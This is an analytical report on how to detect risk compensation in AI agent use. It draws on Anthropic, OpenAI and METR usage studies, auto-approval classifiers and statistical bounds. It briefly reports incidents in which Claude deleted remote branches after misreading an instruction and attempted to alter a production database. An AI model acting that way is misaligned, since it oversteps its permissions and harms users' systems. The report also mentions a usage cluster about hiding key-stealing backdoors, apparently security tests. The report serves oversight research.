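Anthropic cannot use its data on API agents to study sessions. A customer's software sends the model a request containing its standing instructions and the conversation so far. The model replies with a tool call, and the software runs the tool and sends a new request with the result. The software may track 40 such requests as one job, but Anthropic has no reliable way of telling that they belong together. Matching requests by their shared text would work for simple agents, but it would fail when the software shortens or rewrites the history, or splits a job among several agents with separate conversations. Anthropic also cannot measure how long a person has been using a customer's agent.

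Anthropic therefore had Claude judge each call separately, using the accompanying conversation. Claude estimated that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. It also estimated that 73% had some human involvement and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

A small share of calls can mean a large share of jobs. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and every job consists of 40 calls, the share of jobs with an irreversible action could range from 0.8%, if every call in the affected jobs is irreversible, to 32%, if each affected job contains only one such call. The published figures don't narrow this range. The sample also gives more weight to agents that take many steps, so a programming job with 200 file edits counts 200 times as much as a job completed in one call.

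The 73% figure is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. For example, it could mistake a message the agent was moderating for an instruction from the agent's user. If Claude reported a human in a fifth of the calls that had none, the true share would be 66%. The figure could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

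The most important figure for risk compensation is the share of calls that were both irreversible and without a safeguard, which could be anywhere from zero to 0.8% based on the published totals. Anthropic also published two comparisons that come closer to a joint table of risk and safeguards. In one, a human was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. However, a task's complexity is a poor guide to its danger. An agent may need only a single command to delete a customer table, while it can do little damage in the much more complex task of writing a compiler.

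The other comparison plots risk against autonomy, each of which Claude scored from 1 to 10. Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and reported each cluster's average scores. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications scored 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency scored 2.2 and 7.7. Few clusters scored high on both. One that did was about hiding backdoors that steal API keys (6.0 and 8.0), which Anthropic believes consisted largely of security tests.

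A cluster's average scores don't show which of its calls were risky. Suppose a cluster has a mean risk of 4 and a mean autonomy of 5, and half its calls score 1 for risk while the other half score 7. The risky half might score 2 for autonomy, with a person closely directing the agent, while the safe half scores 8. The autonomy scores could equally be reversed, with the risky half running almost unsupervised. Both clusters would appear at the same point on Anthropic's chart. Counting individual calls by risk and autonomy together would distinguish them without session linkage.

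### What the February study leaves open about trend, harm and cause

Anthropic scored the API calls for risk only once, so the study cannot show whether risky delegation was rising. Anthropic says its method could track such a trend in future. This would work only if the labelling model and its instructions stayed the same, since labelling errors that change between samples would look like a change in behaviour. Anthropic uses the scores to compare actions and attaches no exact meaning to any single value.

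Anthropic's closest evidence on outcomes comes from its own employees. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A company's staff changes less from month to month than the public does, so this is a better before-and-after comparison than the experience curves. But Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, and success is different from safety, since an agent may complete its task of fixing a bug but delete a colleague's branch along the way.

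For employees, though, Anthropic also has an internal log of incidents in which Claude did something harmful or unauthorised, such as deleting remote branches after misreading an instruction or attempting to alter a production database. Its account of how it built auto mode describes several cases but gives no rate over time. By matching the log to staff sessions, Anthropic could check whether a new safeguard reduced incidents as much as expected. Staff do not always notice or report incidents, and a change in reporting habits could hide risk compensation, but few other organisations are likely to hold both records for the same people.

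The February study has no comparison group, which limits what it can show about cause. Anthropic argues that better models would have produced sudden jumps in turn length, whereas the growth was smooth. The same reasoning could apply to a safeguard, since a jump in turn length after checkpoints launched would point to compensation. However, the published series starts in the month of the launch. Smooth growth would not rule out compensation either, because people may take weeks to learn how much risk a new feature lets them take.

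### Auto mode raises the auto-approve rate by design

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked by default for approval of every file write and shell command, so users could not start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presents the feature as a solution to this problem. Auto mode launched as a trial on 24 March 2026, opened to all users on 10 July, and became the default five weeks later. A classifier now approves most actions that used to prompt the user.

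Changes to the product therefore raise measures of autonomy. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Much of that increase must come from the removal of permission prompts, and would appear even if users gave Claude the same tasks and watched it just as closely.

The auto-approve rate can move in the opposite direction from risk, since many users already had little protection. Anthropic said in its August announcement that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off all permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had also written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules and sends the commands to the classifier.

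The example below follows 1,000 sessions before and after the default changes. The session numbers are invented, except for the quarter that start in bypass mode. The last column uses the results of Anthropic's test with paid testers and assumes that bypass mode stops nothing.

| Mode | Sessions before | Sessions after | Dangerous commands that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 750 | 50 | 86% |
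| Bypass | 250 | 100 | 100% |
| Auto mode | 0 | 850 | 11% |

The share of sessions without routine prompts rises from 25% to 95%. If each session contained one dangerous command, the number getting through would fall by almost three quarters, from 898 to 237. Nobody in the example delegated anything new, but an analyst who treated auto-approval as risky delegation would calculate that such delegation grew by 280%. For a safeguard that halves harm, that would mean an offset of 280%. The 150 sessions that moved from bypass to auto mode became much safer without affecting the auto-approve rate.

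Approval rates for the remaining manual prompts have also become harder to compare over time. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August, so the share they rejected more than halved. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands. Auto mode may also have changed which users and commands remained in the manual group.

A better proxy would record choices that the default leaves to the user, such as whether people return to manual approval for dangerous work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who still checks each action by hand when a session touches production systems. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews messages to other teams before they go out. Both seem to supervise more closely when mistakes could do more harm. Other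 details in the customers' accounts fit risk compensation better. Zhou often runs three or four sessions in parallel, and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A manager at Garner Health said that employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so their accounts show what people do with auto mode but not how common it is.

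The number of actions that the classifier blocks is another possible proxy, since riskier delegation should produce more blocks, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many were justified. Gusto found at least one block in roughly 10% of its sessions from mid-May 2026, which Vorwerck treats as evidence that the classifier is working. False alarms could produce the same number. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 40 actions would have about a 15% chance of at least one mistaken block, though Gusto's sessions may be shorter and the classifier has changed since those tests.

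Auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), which is Anthropic's clearest figure on how the feature changes work. These users chose auto mode, so they may have been more productive anyway. If the feature did cause them to delegate 25% more work of the same kind, the offset would be about 4% (0.25 × 0.13 ÷ 0.87), because the classifier let through 87% fewer dangerous commands than the paid testers did. The offset would be much larger if the extra work were more dangerous, and neither Anthropic's announcement nor Vorwerck's article reports how the share of high-consequence tasks changed.

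### The June 2026 study and models fitted inside the protected system

Anthropic can release regression results as well as tables of grouped counts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, Claude estimated the kind of work, its value on a freelance market, the user's occupation and, on a five-point scale, the user's expertise in the task. The researchers then fitted regressions to the individual records and published the coefficients without the records.

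The study measured delegation by how much Claude did after each instruction. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Because experts might take on different work, the regression controlled for type of work, task value, month, occupation and model family. With these controls, each step up in expertise was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to 41% more actions, compared with 140% in the raw figures. Much of the raw gap therefore seems to come from other differences between the sessions, which the grouped averages alone could not have shown.

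The researchers also clustered the standard errors by user. An ordinary regression treats every session as independent evidence, but 50 sessions by one person mostly repeat that person's habits. Clustering accounts for this and usually widens the margin of error. It requires linking sessions by the same person, so the study shows that Anthropic can use such links inside its protected system without releasing them.

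Its results on delegation fit Anthropic's view that people supervise at a higher level as they gain skill. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. With other factors held constant, 15% of novice sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. But the expertise rating depended partly on what users asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected its mistakes, so the data cannot show independently that experts supervise well.

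The study also found that the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying it, configuring it and running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21% in seven months. This is the closest the study comes to showing a trend in risky delegation, because such work can affect live systems, although the category also includes harmless monitoring. The increase has no single obvious cause, since new models, new users and the trial of auto mode all arrived in the same period.

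To estimate offset, Anthropic could fit a different regression to the same kind of records:

risky share of person *i* in week *t* = *a*(*i*) + *b*(*t*) + *β* × safeguard(*i*, *t*) + error

Here *a*(*i*) is person *i*'s usual level of risky delegation, *b*(*t*) is the change common to everyone in week *t*, and safeguard(*i*, *t*) is 1 if the person had the safeguard that week and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *β* is the average change in risky delegation that accompanied the safeguard. It would show whether the same people changed their behavior and whether the safeguard caused the change, if some people received the safeguard later than others for reasons unrelated to their habits.

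The June sample has too few sessions per person to show how individuals' behavior changes over time. It contains 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each, so at least 70,000 people must appear only once. Anthropic would need to sample the same accounts repeatedly, as it did when it linked survey answers to usage for its June Economic Index report.

An offset study would also have to drop some of the controls in the June regressions, which compare people doing the same type of work at the same value. Those controls make sense for studying how expertise affects delegation. But a user who feels safer may respond by handing over production work instead of practice projects. Comparing production sessions only with each other would remove that response, and the estimate could show no compensation even if there was a great deal.

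Publishing regression coefficients can also reveal information about individual sessions. If a regression includes a separate term for every combination of occupation and month, and only one session falls in a given combination, the model will fit that session exactly. Anyone who knew all the coefficients and the session's other characteristics could then calculate its outcome. Clio's aggregation minimums for clusters would also have to apply to the groups within a regression.

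## OpenAI's study of Codex use in three populations

Codex, first released in April 2025, is OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, comparable to Claude Code. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) compared its use among people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's own staff. It found that the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. If a safeguard had been introduced in the same months, a rise of that size could easily have been mistaken for risk compensation.

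### What the pipeline reads and releases

Language models labelled a sample of requests, and the researchers analysed totals of the labels without reading users' messages. One classifier matched each request to a type of user, such as "backend engineer" or "travel", and each user received their most frequent label from the previous 30 days. Another sorted requests into a fixed two-level list of tasks. A third, run on the small model gpt-5-mini, estimated how many minutes of human work a request represented. Because the categories are fixed in advance, the counts are easier to compare between months than Clio's open-ended clusters, whose boundaries shift.

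The task mix came from 4% of individual and organisational users, but the estimates of task length came from only 0.1% of individual accounts, all of which had allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

To study organisations, the researchers used a group of firms with good job-title records. They had gpt-5-mini sort the titles by role and seniority without seeing anything else about the person. The paper's only disclosure minimum applies to these titles. To protect employers from being recognised, a title appears only if at least two outside organisations use it, or if OpenAI's own staff do. The most common clinical title, held by 3.5% of users in that group, is blacked out because only one organisation uses it. The paper gives no minimum size for the groups behind its charts.

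OpenAI described a stricter arrangement for its earlier study of ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) also relied on automated labels, for messages sent on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. The researchers related the labels to users' jobs and education in a data clean room, a secure environment that accepts only pre-approved queries. It returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. OpenAI (2026) also applies differential privacy, which adds random noise, to Signals, its regular series of ChatGPT statistics. Johnston and colleagues mention no added noise. Leaving it out makes figures more precise but gives users no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

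### Growth in the three populations

The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Usage differed widely between the three populations, as these figures for the weeks before 11 June show.

| | Individual accounts | Organisational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | Free, Go, Plus, Pro | Business, Enterprise | Internal |
| Codex users among people active on ChatGPT or Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
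| Codex's share of output tokens (units of generated text) | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Users sending a task of over eight hours | 2.1% in December, 25.6% in May | Not published | Not published |

More than 10% of all Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. This is the study's closest measure of supervision, since a person running three agents cannot watch each of them closely. But the paper gives the breakdown for only one week, so it cannot show whether people were giving each agent less attention than before.

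The researchers also measured how long agents ran each day, and the heaviest users' totals rose in all three populations. Their method counts pauses of up to 30 minutes as running time, so an agent that waits 20 minutes for a user to approve a command would seem to be working the whole time. If a new safeguard removed the approval prompt, measured running time could fall even though the user had delegated the same work and was watching it less.

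### What the tenfold rise measures

The rise from 2.1% to 25.6% is twelvefold. The paper's abstract gives a "nearly tenfold" rise, measured from the start of the year, and a January share of about 2.7% would be consistent with both figures. Over the same five months, the share of users who sent at least one task of an hour or more only doubled, from 35.4% to 70.2%.

The December figure may depend on very few people. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* gives the recent user count, and a fivefold rise to that level implies about a million users in January. A 0.1% sample of a million is 1,000 people, of whom 2.1% is 21. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between 1.4% and 3.2%, and the growth between eightfold and eighteenfold.

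The share of users who sent at least one long task also depends on how often people use Codex. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a long task. Someone who sends 20 requests a month has a 2% chance of sending at least one, and someone who sends 300 has a 26% chance. More frequent use could therefore explain part of the rise even if the kind of work people request did not change. Explaining the entire rise this way would take a fifteenfold increase in requests, which few users are likely to have made. People who send more requests are also more likely to have at least one wrongly classified as a long task.

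Johnston and colleagues tested the model's time estimates on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and found a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. Contest problems are short and self-contained, so the test is weak evidence that the model can distinguish a six-hour job from a ten-hour one. *How agents are transforming work* (2026), an article OpenAI published alongside the paper, describes the thresholds as "directional rather than exact" and adds that the model judges from transcripts of Codex sessions. If newer versions of Codex do more work for the same request, the model may give it a longer time estimate.

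Length, like task complexity in Anthropic's API study, is also a poor guide to danger. The task categories are more closely related to risk, since one covers setting up and repairing computing environments, including credentials. However, that category groups work on a programmer's own laptop with work on live production systems. The classifier also labels tasks by what the user asked for and ignores the tools the agent used. If a user asks for a bug fix and the agent restarts a live server to test it, the request counts as bug fixing.

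The paper contains no figures on approval settings, sandboxes or harm, so it cannot show whether long tasks ran with less supervision or did more damage.

### Newcomers or changed habits

If every long task were risky, a tenfold rise in long tasks would, by the offset formula, cancel the entire benefit of a safeguard that removes 90% of harm (9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 100%). The rise would be evidence of compensation only if people had changed their behaviour. When the user base is growing quickly, the rise may instead come from new users who behave differently from existing ones.

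A hypothetical product has 100,000 users, and 1% of them, or 1,000 people, send a long task each month. Five months later it has 500,000 users, and 10%, or 50,000, send one. If the original users have not changed, 1,000 of them still send a long task, and the other 49,000 people are 12.25% of the 400,000 newcomers. The table gives three more ways to reach the same total.

| | Original users (100,000) | Newcomers (400,000) | Everyone |
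|---|---|---|---|
| Original users did not change | 1% | 12.25% | 10% |
| Both groups ended up alike | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Original users changed more | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Newcomers started where the original users had | 46% | 1% | 10% |

The overall figure is consistent with any share from 0% to 50% among the original users. In the first row, none of them delegates more than before, while in the last, nearly half have begun sending long tasks.

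Codex's new users differed from its old ones. OpenAI opened the product to its Free and Go plans, launched desktop apps for macOS and Windows, and then updated the app for office work. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of individual users who were not developers grew 137-fold. These people may have brought smaller jobs. Anthropic (2026) found this pattern on its chat website, where new sign-ups around February brought more casual users and the average time a person would need for a task fell by about two minutes. If Codex's newcomers were equally casual, they lowered the overall share, and the original users must have changed more than the published rise suggests. But the newcomers arrived when the models could handle longer jobs, and may have seen no reason to start with short ones.

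Some newcomers may be compensating for risk. For example, someone might avoid agents until a sandbox makes them seem safe, then hand over a day's work. Usage records contain no earlier behaviour for that person, so they would appear to be a newcomer who delegates large tasks.

### Cohort tables and fixed groups

A cohort table would separate newcomers from existing users. Each row would cover the people who first used Codex in a given month, and each column would give the share who sent a long task in a later month. If the original users had not changed, their row would stay near 1%. If newcomers had started at the same share as the original users, the original users' row would climb to 46%.

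Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016) showed in *Averaging Gone Wrong* how misleading an aggregate figure can be without this breakdown. The average length of a Reddit comment fell over the years, yet among users who joined in the same year, comments became steadily longer after an initial drop. Later cohorts wrote shorter comments, which pulled the overall average down. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) collects further examples from online behaviour.

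Cohorts also lose members, which can create a false trend, as may have happened in Anthropic's experience curves. Barbosa and colleagues found that less active Reddit users left while those who stayed had been more active from the start, which made it look as if people posted more the longer they stayed. Following only accounts that were active in both periods avoids this problem, but the result then describes only people who stayed.

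Johnston and colleagues report results by account type, kind of work, job title and seniority, but not by when users joined, and they don't follow a fixed group of accounts. OpenAI probably has the data for both analyses, unless it has already deleted the older conversations. Its task-length sample consists of accounts rather than single messages, and checking whether someone sent at least one long task already requires collecting that person's requests for the month.

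OpenAI has done similar cohort analysis for ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues reported how different kinds of use grew within cohorts, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarised the result as cohorts becoming more active over time. The 0.1% Codex sample would be too small for this analysis. If it contained 1,000 users in December and 200 of them had joined in the same month, only about four people in that cohort would have sent a long task.

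The same problem affects OpenAI's comparisons between companies. *Enterprise signals*, a later OpenAI report on business customers, ranked firms each month by output tokens per active user and compared the top tenth with a middle tenth. The gap grew from 2.6-fold in January 2026 to 8.3-fold in June. But the top tenth in June may not contain the same firms as in January, so the comparison doesn't show how much any particular firm changed. The mix of users within firms also changed, with weekly Codex users growing 108-fold in legal jobs and fivefold in engineering since February.

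A cohort table or a fixed group of users would not show what caused a change, because existing Codex users got new models and apps in the same months.

### What OpenAI's staff add

OpenAI's own employees, like Anthropic's, come closest to a fixed group, and almost all of them were using Codex every week by mid-2026. OpenAI knows their jobs from its records, and the researchers used a small sample of employees to check the classifier that sorts users by type. The classifier labelled over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers. Because the jobs are known, an analyst could compare how lawyers used Codex before and after a safeguard was introduced, without relying on a model to infer who was a lawyer.

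The staff figures also show that habits can change quickly in a fairly stable group. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much output across Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. This makes it more plausible that existing users outside the company changed their habits too, although output measures the amount of work, not its risk.

However, outside users are unlikely to have changed their use of Codex for the same reasons as OpenAI's employees, who have no usage limits and know the models unusually well. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026, during a company effort to encourage delegation that included training sessions and regular feedback. Anyone looking for risk compensation in those figures would have to separate it from the effect of that encouragement.

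Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI is not a typical workplace and present its staff as an example of what Codex use may look like when people face few barriers to it. To give early warning of risk compensation, the staff data would need to include a measure of what people delegate as well as how much. The paper estimates task length only for individual accounts, whose membership was changing fast, and not for employees, the group with the most stable membership.

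## METR's study of Claude Code sessions before and after a model release

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, studied about 250,000 Claude Code sessions from a period in April and May 2026 that spanned Anthropic's release of a new Claude model. METR wanted to know whether newer models save people more time. If a safeguard had been released on that date instead, the same design would have been a before-and-after test of how users responded to it. No other published study of agent use has come closer to such a test.

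### How the pilot worked

The METR study was part of a pilot in which Anthropic let three outside groups run their own questions through Clio. The other two were the Stanford team that studied the stakes of chat conversations and the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford. Anthropic chose groups that it already knew and that had expertise it lacked, and work began in February 2026. Each group wrote its questions, and Anthropic's staff helped phrase them for Clio. Clio first ran the questions on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, so that the researchers could see real output and revise their wording. After Anthropic's legal and privacy teams approved the final version, Clio ran it on about 250,000 conversations per group, all from Free, Pro and Max users.

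Anthropic staff read every cluster before handing over the results. They removed or redacted 1.8% of METR's clusters, which held about 3% of the conversations, and similar shares for the other two groups. The researchers then had roughly 60 days to analyse the data and write a first draft. Anthropic could correct descriptions of its method but had no say over the findings. It has published the tables the researchers received.

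In Oxford's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. These are correlations within conversations, and they don't show whether Claude's behaviour or the user's mood came first.

### What METR has found so far

METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI and compared the estimate with the time the task took. According to Anthropic, the preliminary results indicate that newer models save significantly more time than older ones, and Claude's estimates correlated with completion times METR already had from an earlier study of developers. Neither METR's home page in early December nor its *Notes*, a list of informal research updates whose newest entry is dated 16 November 2026, included a finished write-up.

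Usage records appeal to METR partly because experiments have become harder to run. In February, METR (2026) reported problems with a trial that randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. A randomised trial of a safeguard, such as an undo function, would be the best way to show causation, but it could also lose participants if developers refused to give up the safeguard.

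The same month, METR tried a cheaper method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff. It estimated how long the work would have taken without AI and divided that by the time each person spent working with the agent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR regards them as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly because people give agents low-value work they would otherwise have skipped.

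Anyone using this measure to study offset would need to be careful, because it rises when people supervise less. Suppose a task would take an engineer two hours. A user who types something in six ten-minute periods is counted as spending an hour on it, so the factor is 2. If the same user gives one instruction, leaves, and returns once to collect the result, the time falls to 20 minutes and the factor rises to 6, though the model and task are the same. The instructions for METR's judge model also count a task as successful if the user moves on without complaint, so a task can count as a success because the user didn't check the work and missed a mistake. In the trial, days with more agents running at once also tended to have higher factors. If the pilot measured time in the same way, part of the time saving attributed to newer models could come from less supervision.

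Errors in the judge's estimates matter less if they are constant. In the staff trial, the judge's estimates were typically within two to three times the human estimates. A judge that doubled every estimate would double the factor for both models, so the ratio between them would not change. The comparison would be wrong if the newer model produced longer transcripts and the judge treated length as a sign of difficulty.

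A researcher with METR's data can compare sessions by model or by date, and the two comparisons can give different results. Suppose enthusiasts run a quarter of all sessions and auto-approve 60% of them, while everyone else auto-approves 20%, for an overall rate of 30%. On release day, the enthusiasts all switch to the new model and nobody changes any other habit. Sessions with the new model show 60% auto-approval and sessions with the old one show 20%, although the overall rate is 30% both before and after. A test of an optional safeguard should therefore compare all sessions before its release date with all sessions after it, including those of people who never turned the safeguard on. This comparison still doesn't establish cause, since anything else that changed on that date would affect the result too.

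### Stanford's figure is a level

According to Anthropic's summary of the Stanford study, over half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Shao and colleagues put 44% in the consequential tier and another 12% in the high-stakes tier above it. These percentages exclude the 34% of conversations that contained no task to assess, so consequential and high-stakes work made up about 37% of the whole sample.

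A comparison over time would depend heavily on the choice of denominator. If casual chat grew from 34% to 44% of conversations, the share of all conversations that involved consequential work would fall from 37% to 31%, even if people brought the same mix of tasks as before. Topics also affect the result. About 24% of conversations on legal and financial guidance were high-stakes, twice the overall rate. Stanford's two-week window opened ten days after the US tax deadline, and a window that included the deadline would probably have produced a higher share of high-stakes conversations even if no one had become bolder.

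The figure therefore covers two weeks and could serve as a baseline if Anthropic ran the same questions again. It would still describe chat, where users who ask for help with a client email normally send it themselves, whereas an agent can send it for them.

### What two unlinked samples can show about individuals

Suppose that 30% of users have auto-approve on before a safeguard is introduced and 40% have it on afterwards, measured in separate samples of the same population. The second offset question is whether the same people changed. The two percentages are consistent with a wide range of answers, three of which are shown in the table.

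| | Least switching | Settings unrelated over time | Most switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both times | 30% | 12% | 0% |
| Switched on | 10% | 28% | 40% |
| Switched off | 0% | 18% | 30% |
| Off both times | 60% | 42% | 30% |

In every column, the total share with the setting on is 30% before and 40% after. The share with it on both times can be at most 30%, the smaller total, and as low as 0%, because the two totals add up to less than 100%. Subtracting that share from each total shows that between 10% and 40% switched the setting on and between 0% and 30% switched it off. These limits are called Fréchet bounds. *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice* (2023) uses them to limit how many consumers could have changed their choice when prices changed, and shows that the totals alone cannot give a narrower range.

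A larger sample does not narrow the range for the share of users who switched the setting on. With 125,000 sessions on each side of the release date, chance would move each total by less than 0.3 percentage points, but the range would still be 30 points wide. The range is narrower when nearly everyone uses the setting. If auto-approval rose from 80% to 90% of users, at least 70% must have had it on both before and after the release, so between 10% and 20% switched it on.

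In *Ordinal Distributional Change and Conservative Transition Benchmarks*, Tabri (2026) calculates the smallest movement between ordered categories that could have produced an observed change. In surveys about money sent to Lebanon from abroad, even this minimum required some people to go from receiving nothing to receiving money regularly. A similar calculation could treat manual approval, auto mode and bypass mode as ordered categories. It would give only the minimum change, which could be less than the actual change.

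Even the minimum of 10% depends on two assumptions that often fail in usage data. One is that the population stays the same. New users can raise a total even if existing users don't change their behavior, as may have happened with long Codex tasks. A short study period may not prevent this, because a product growing as fast as Claude Code was in early 2026 gains a sixth more users in about ten days.

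The totals must also count people, but Clio samples conversations. Suppose 100 users each run ten sessions a week, and 30 of them always use auto-approve. If those 30 increase to about 16 sessions a week and the others stay at ten, auto-approved sessions rise from 30% to 40% of the total, although no one has changed the setting.

Linking even some of the records would narrow the range. *Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) works out how much incomplete records can narrow such a range when nothing is known about why some are missing. Suppose a developer can link the records of half its users, and this half contains 15 of the 30 percentage points of users who auto-approved before the release and 20 of the 40 who did so after. If people who auto-approved both times account for 12 points in the linked half, they could account for anywhere from 0 to 15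 points in the unlinked half. The share of all users who started auto-approving must then be between 13% and 28%. This range is half as wide as the original, and it doesn't assume that linked users resemble the others.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) provides some evidence of how far population totals can mislead. The study followed about 12,000 users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot, from April to September 2024 and also sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from the whole population. Changes in the population were about three times as large as changes in individuals, mostly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. If the same ratio held for agents, an analyst who attributed the whole population trend to risk compensation would overstate it threefold. But the study did not examine a safeguard, and chatting with a search engine may be a more settled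 habit than delegating work to an agent. The researchers also caution that their averages could hide individuals who moved in opposite directions, as in the right-hand column of the table.

### Joint tables of supervision and risk

Separate totals for supervision and risk also don't show how many risky sessions were unsupervised, and the uncertainty grows when an analyst compares two periods. If auto-approved sessions rise from 30% to 40% and risky ones from 4% to 6%, the share of sessions that were both could have fallen by as much as four percentage points or risen by as much as six.

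A joint table removes this uncertainty without linking anyone's sessions, since each session already has both labels. The hypothetical example below compares 10,000 sessions before a safeguard with 10,000 after it. The two "after" columns have identical totals.

| Sessions | Before | After, if users stay careful | After, if users compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, auto-approved | 120 | 60 | 480 |
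| Risky, manually approved | 280 | 540 | 120 |
| Other, auto-approved | 2,880 | 3,940 | 3,520 |
| Other, manually approved | 6,720 | 5,460 | 5,880 |

In one case unsupervised risky sessions halve, and in the other they quadruple. With separate totals, the two would look the same.

The tables that Shao and colleagues received show this overlap for chat. Users reworked Claude's output in 60% of consequential conversations and 52% of high-stakes ones, while requests for explanation rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues interpret the rise as closer scrutiny when they report it, but they warn in their conclusions that it could mean weaker oversight where it matters most. A joint table shows how often two labels coincide, but someone must still decide whether asking for an explanation counts as supervision.

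A before-and-after study needs a third feature in the table, the period. Suppose a developer publishes tables of supervision by period, risk by period, and supervision by risk across the whole study. The first two give the totals used above, and the third shows 600 sessions that were both risky and auto-approved. The published tables would be the same whether all 600 took place after the safeguard or 400 took place before it and 200 after. The developer can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the supervision-by-risk table separately for each period.

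### Why each study draws its own sample

Every run in the pilot used a new random sample, so Anthropic does not expect outsiders to identify people by combining studies. Auditors at Imperial College London tried to identify users from the released data and could not. Anthropic says it would reassess the risk if several studies shared a sample or if it "supported longitudinal research", which follows the same people over time.

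Suppose a developer published two counts of risky users from one fixed group, and the only change in between was that one person left. If the count fell from 57 to 56, anyone who knew who had left would learn that this person had been counted as risky. Drawing a new sample for each count protects against this because random variation hides such small differences. In a sample of 250,000 sessions of which 4% are risky, the count of risky sessions typically varies by about 100 from one draw to the next.

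Long records also make people distinctive. Ten monthly answers to a yes-or-no question can form 1,024 sequences. With 12,500 users, each sequence would have only about 12 people on average, and some would have just one. Anthropic's privacy standard, which follows draft European guidance on anonymisation, rules out releasing a combination of attributes that is unique to one person.

But the lack of information in one count about the individuals in the other also prevents an analyst from answering the second offset question. METR's design has the same problem, even though its sessions from before and after the release came from a single run. Suppose 5 million people each run ten sessions before a release and ten after, and Clio draws 250,000 of the 100 million sessions at random. Only about 3,000 people would have sessions in the sample from both periods, nearly all with one from each, and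 the published tables would not distinguish them from everyone else.

Sampling people instead of sessions would make much better use of the same amount of data. The 250,000 sessions could be the complete records of 12,500 people. The developer would then need to release only the four cells of the switching table, not anyone's sequence. If 10% had switched auto-approve on, that cell would hold 1,250 people, far above any minimum group size mentioned so far. Hicke and Tomlinson similarly kept the linked records inside Microsoft and reported only averages over more than 200 users. Anthropic's pilot offered outside researchers nothing comparable, although the company has linked survey answers to usage in its own work.

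### One attempt at the wording

Researchers at Anthropic revise their questions many times over several weeks. Outside groups could not do this on Claude data because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review, so they could practise only on WildChat.

WildChat is a poor dataset for piloting a study of agents. Its users chatted with GPT models on a public website, so it contains no approval prompts. Claude should answer "no" every time to a question such as "Did the user turn off approval for a risky command?", so the test would not measure how often Claude misses a real case. WildChat's users are also unusual. Anthropic considers WildChat more casual and creative than its own traffic, while Hicke and Tomlinson found that it most resembles the heaviest users of Bing Copilot, with much more programming and creative writing than Copilot's typical user. Both can be true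 because Claude and Copilot have different customers.

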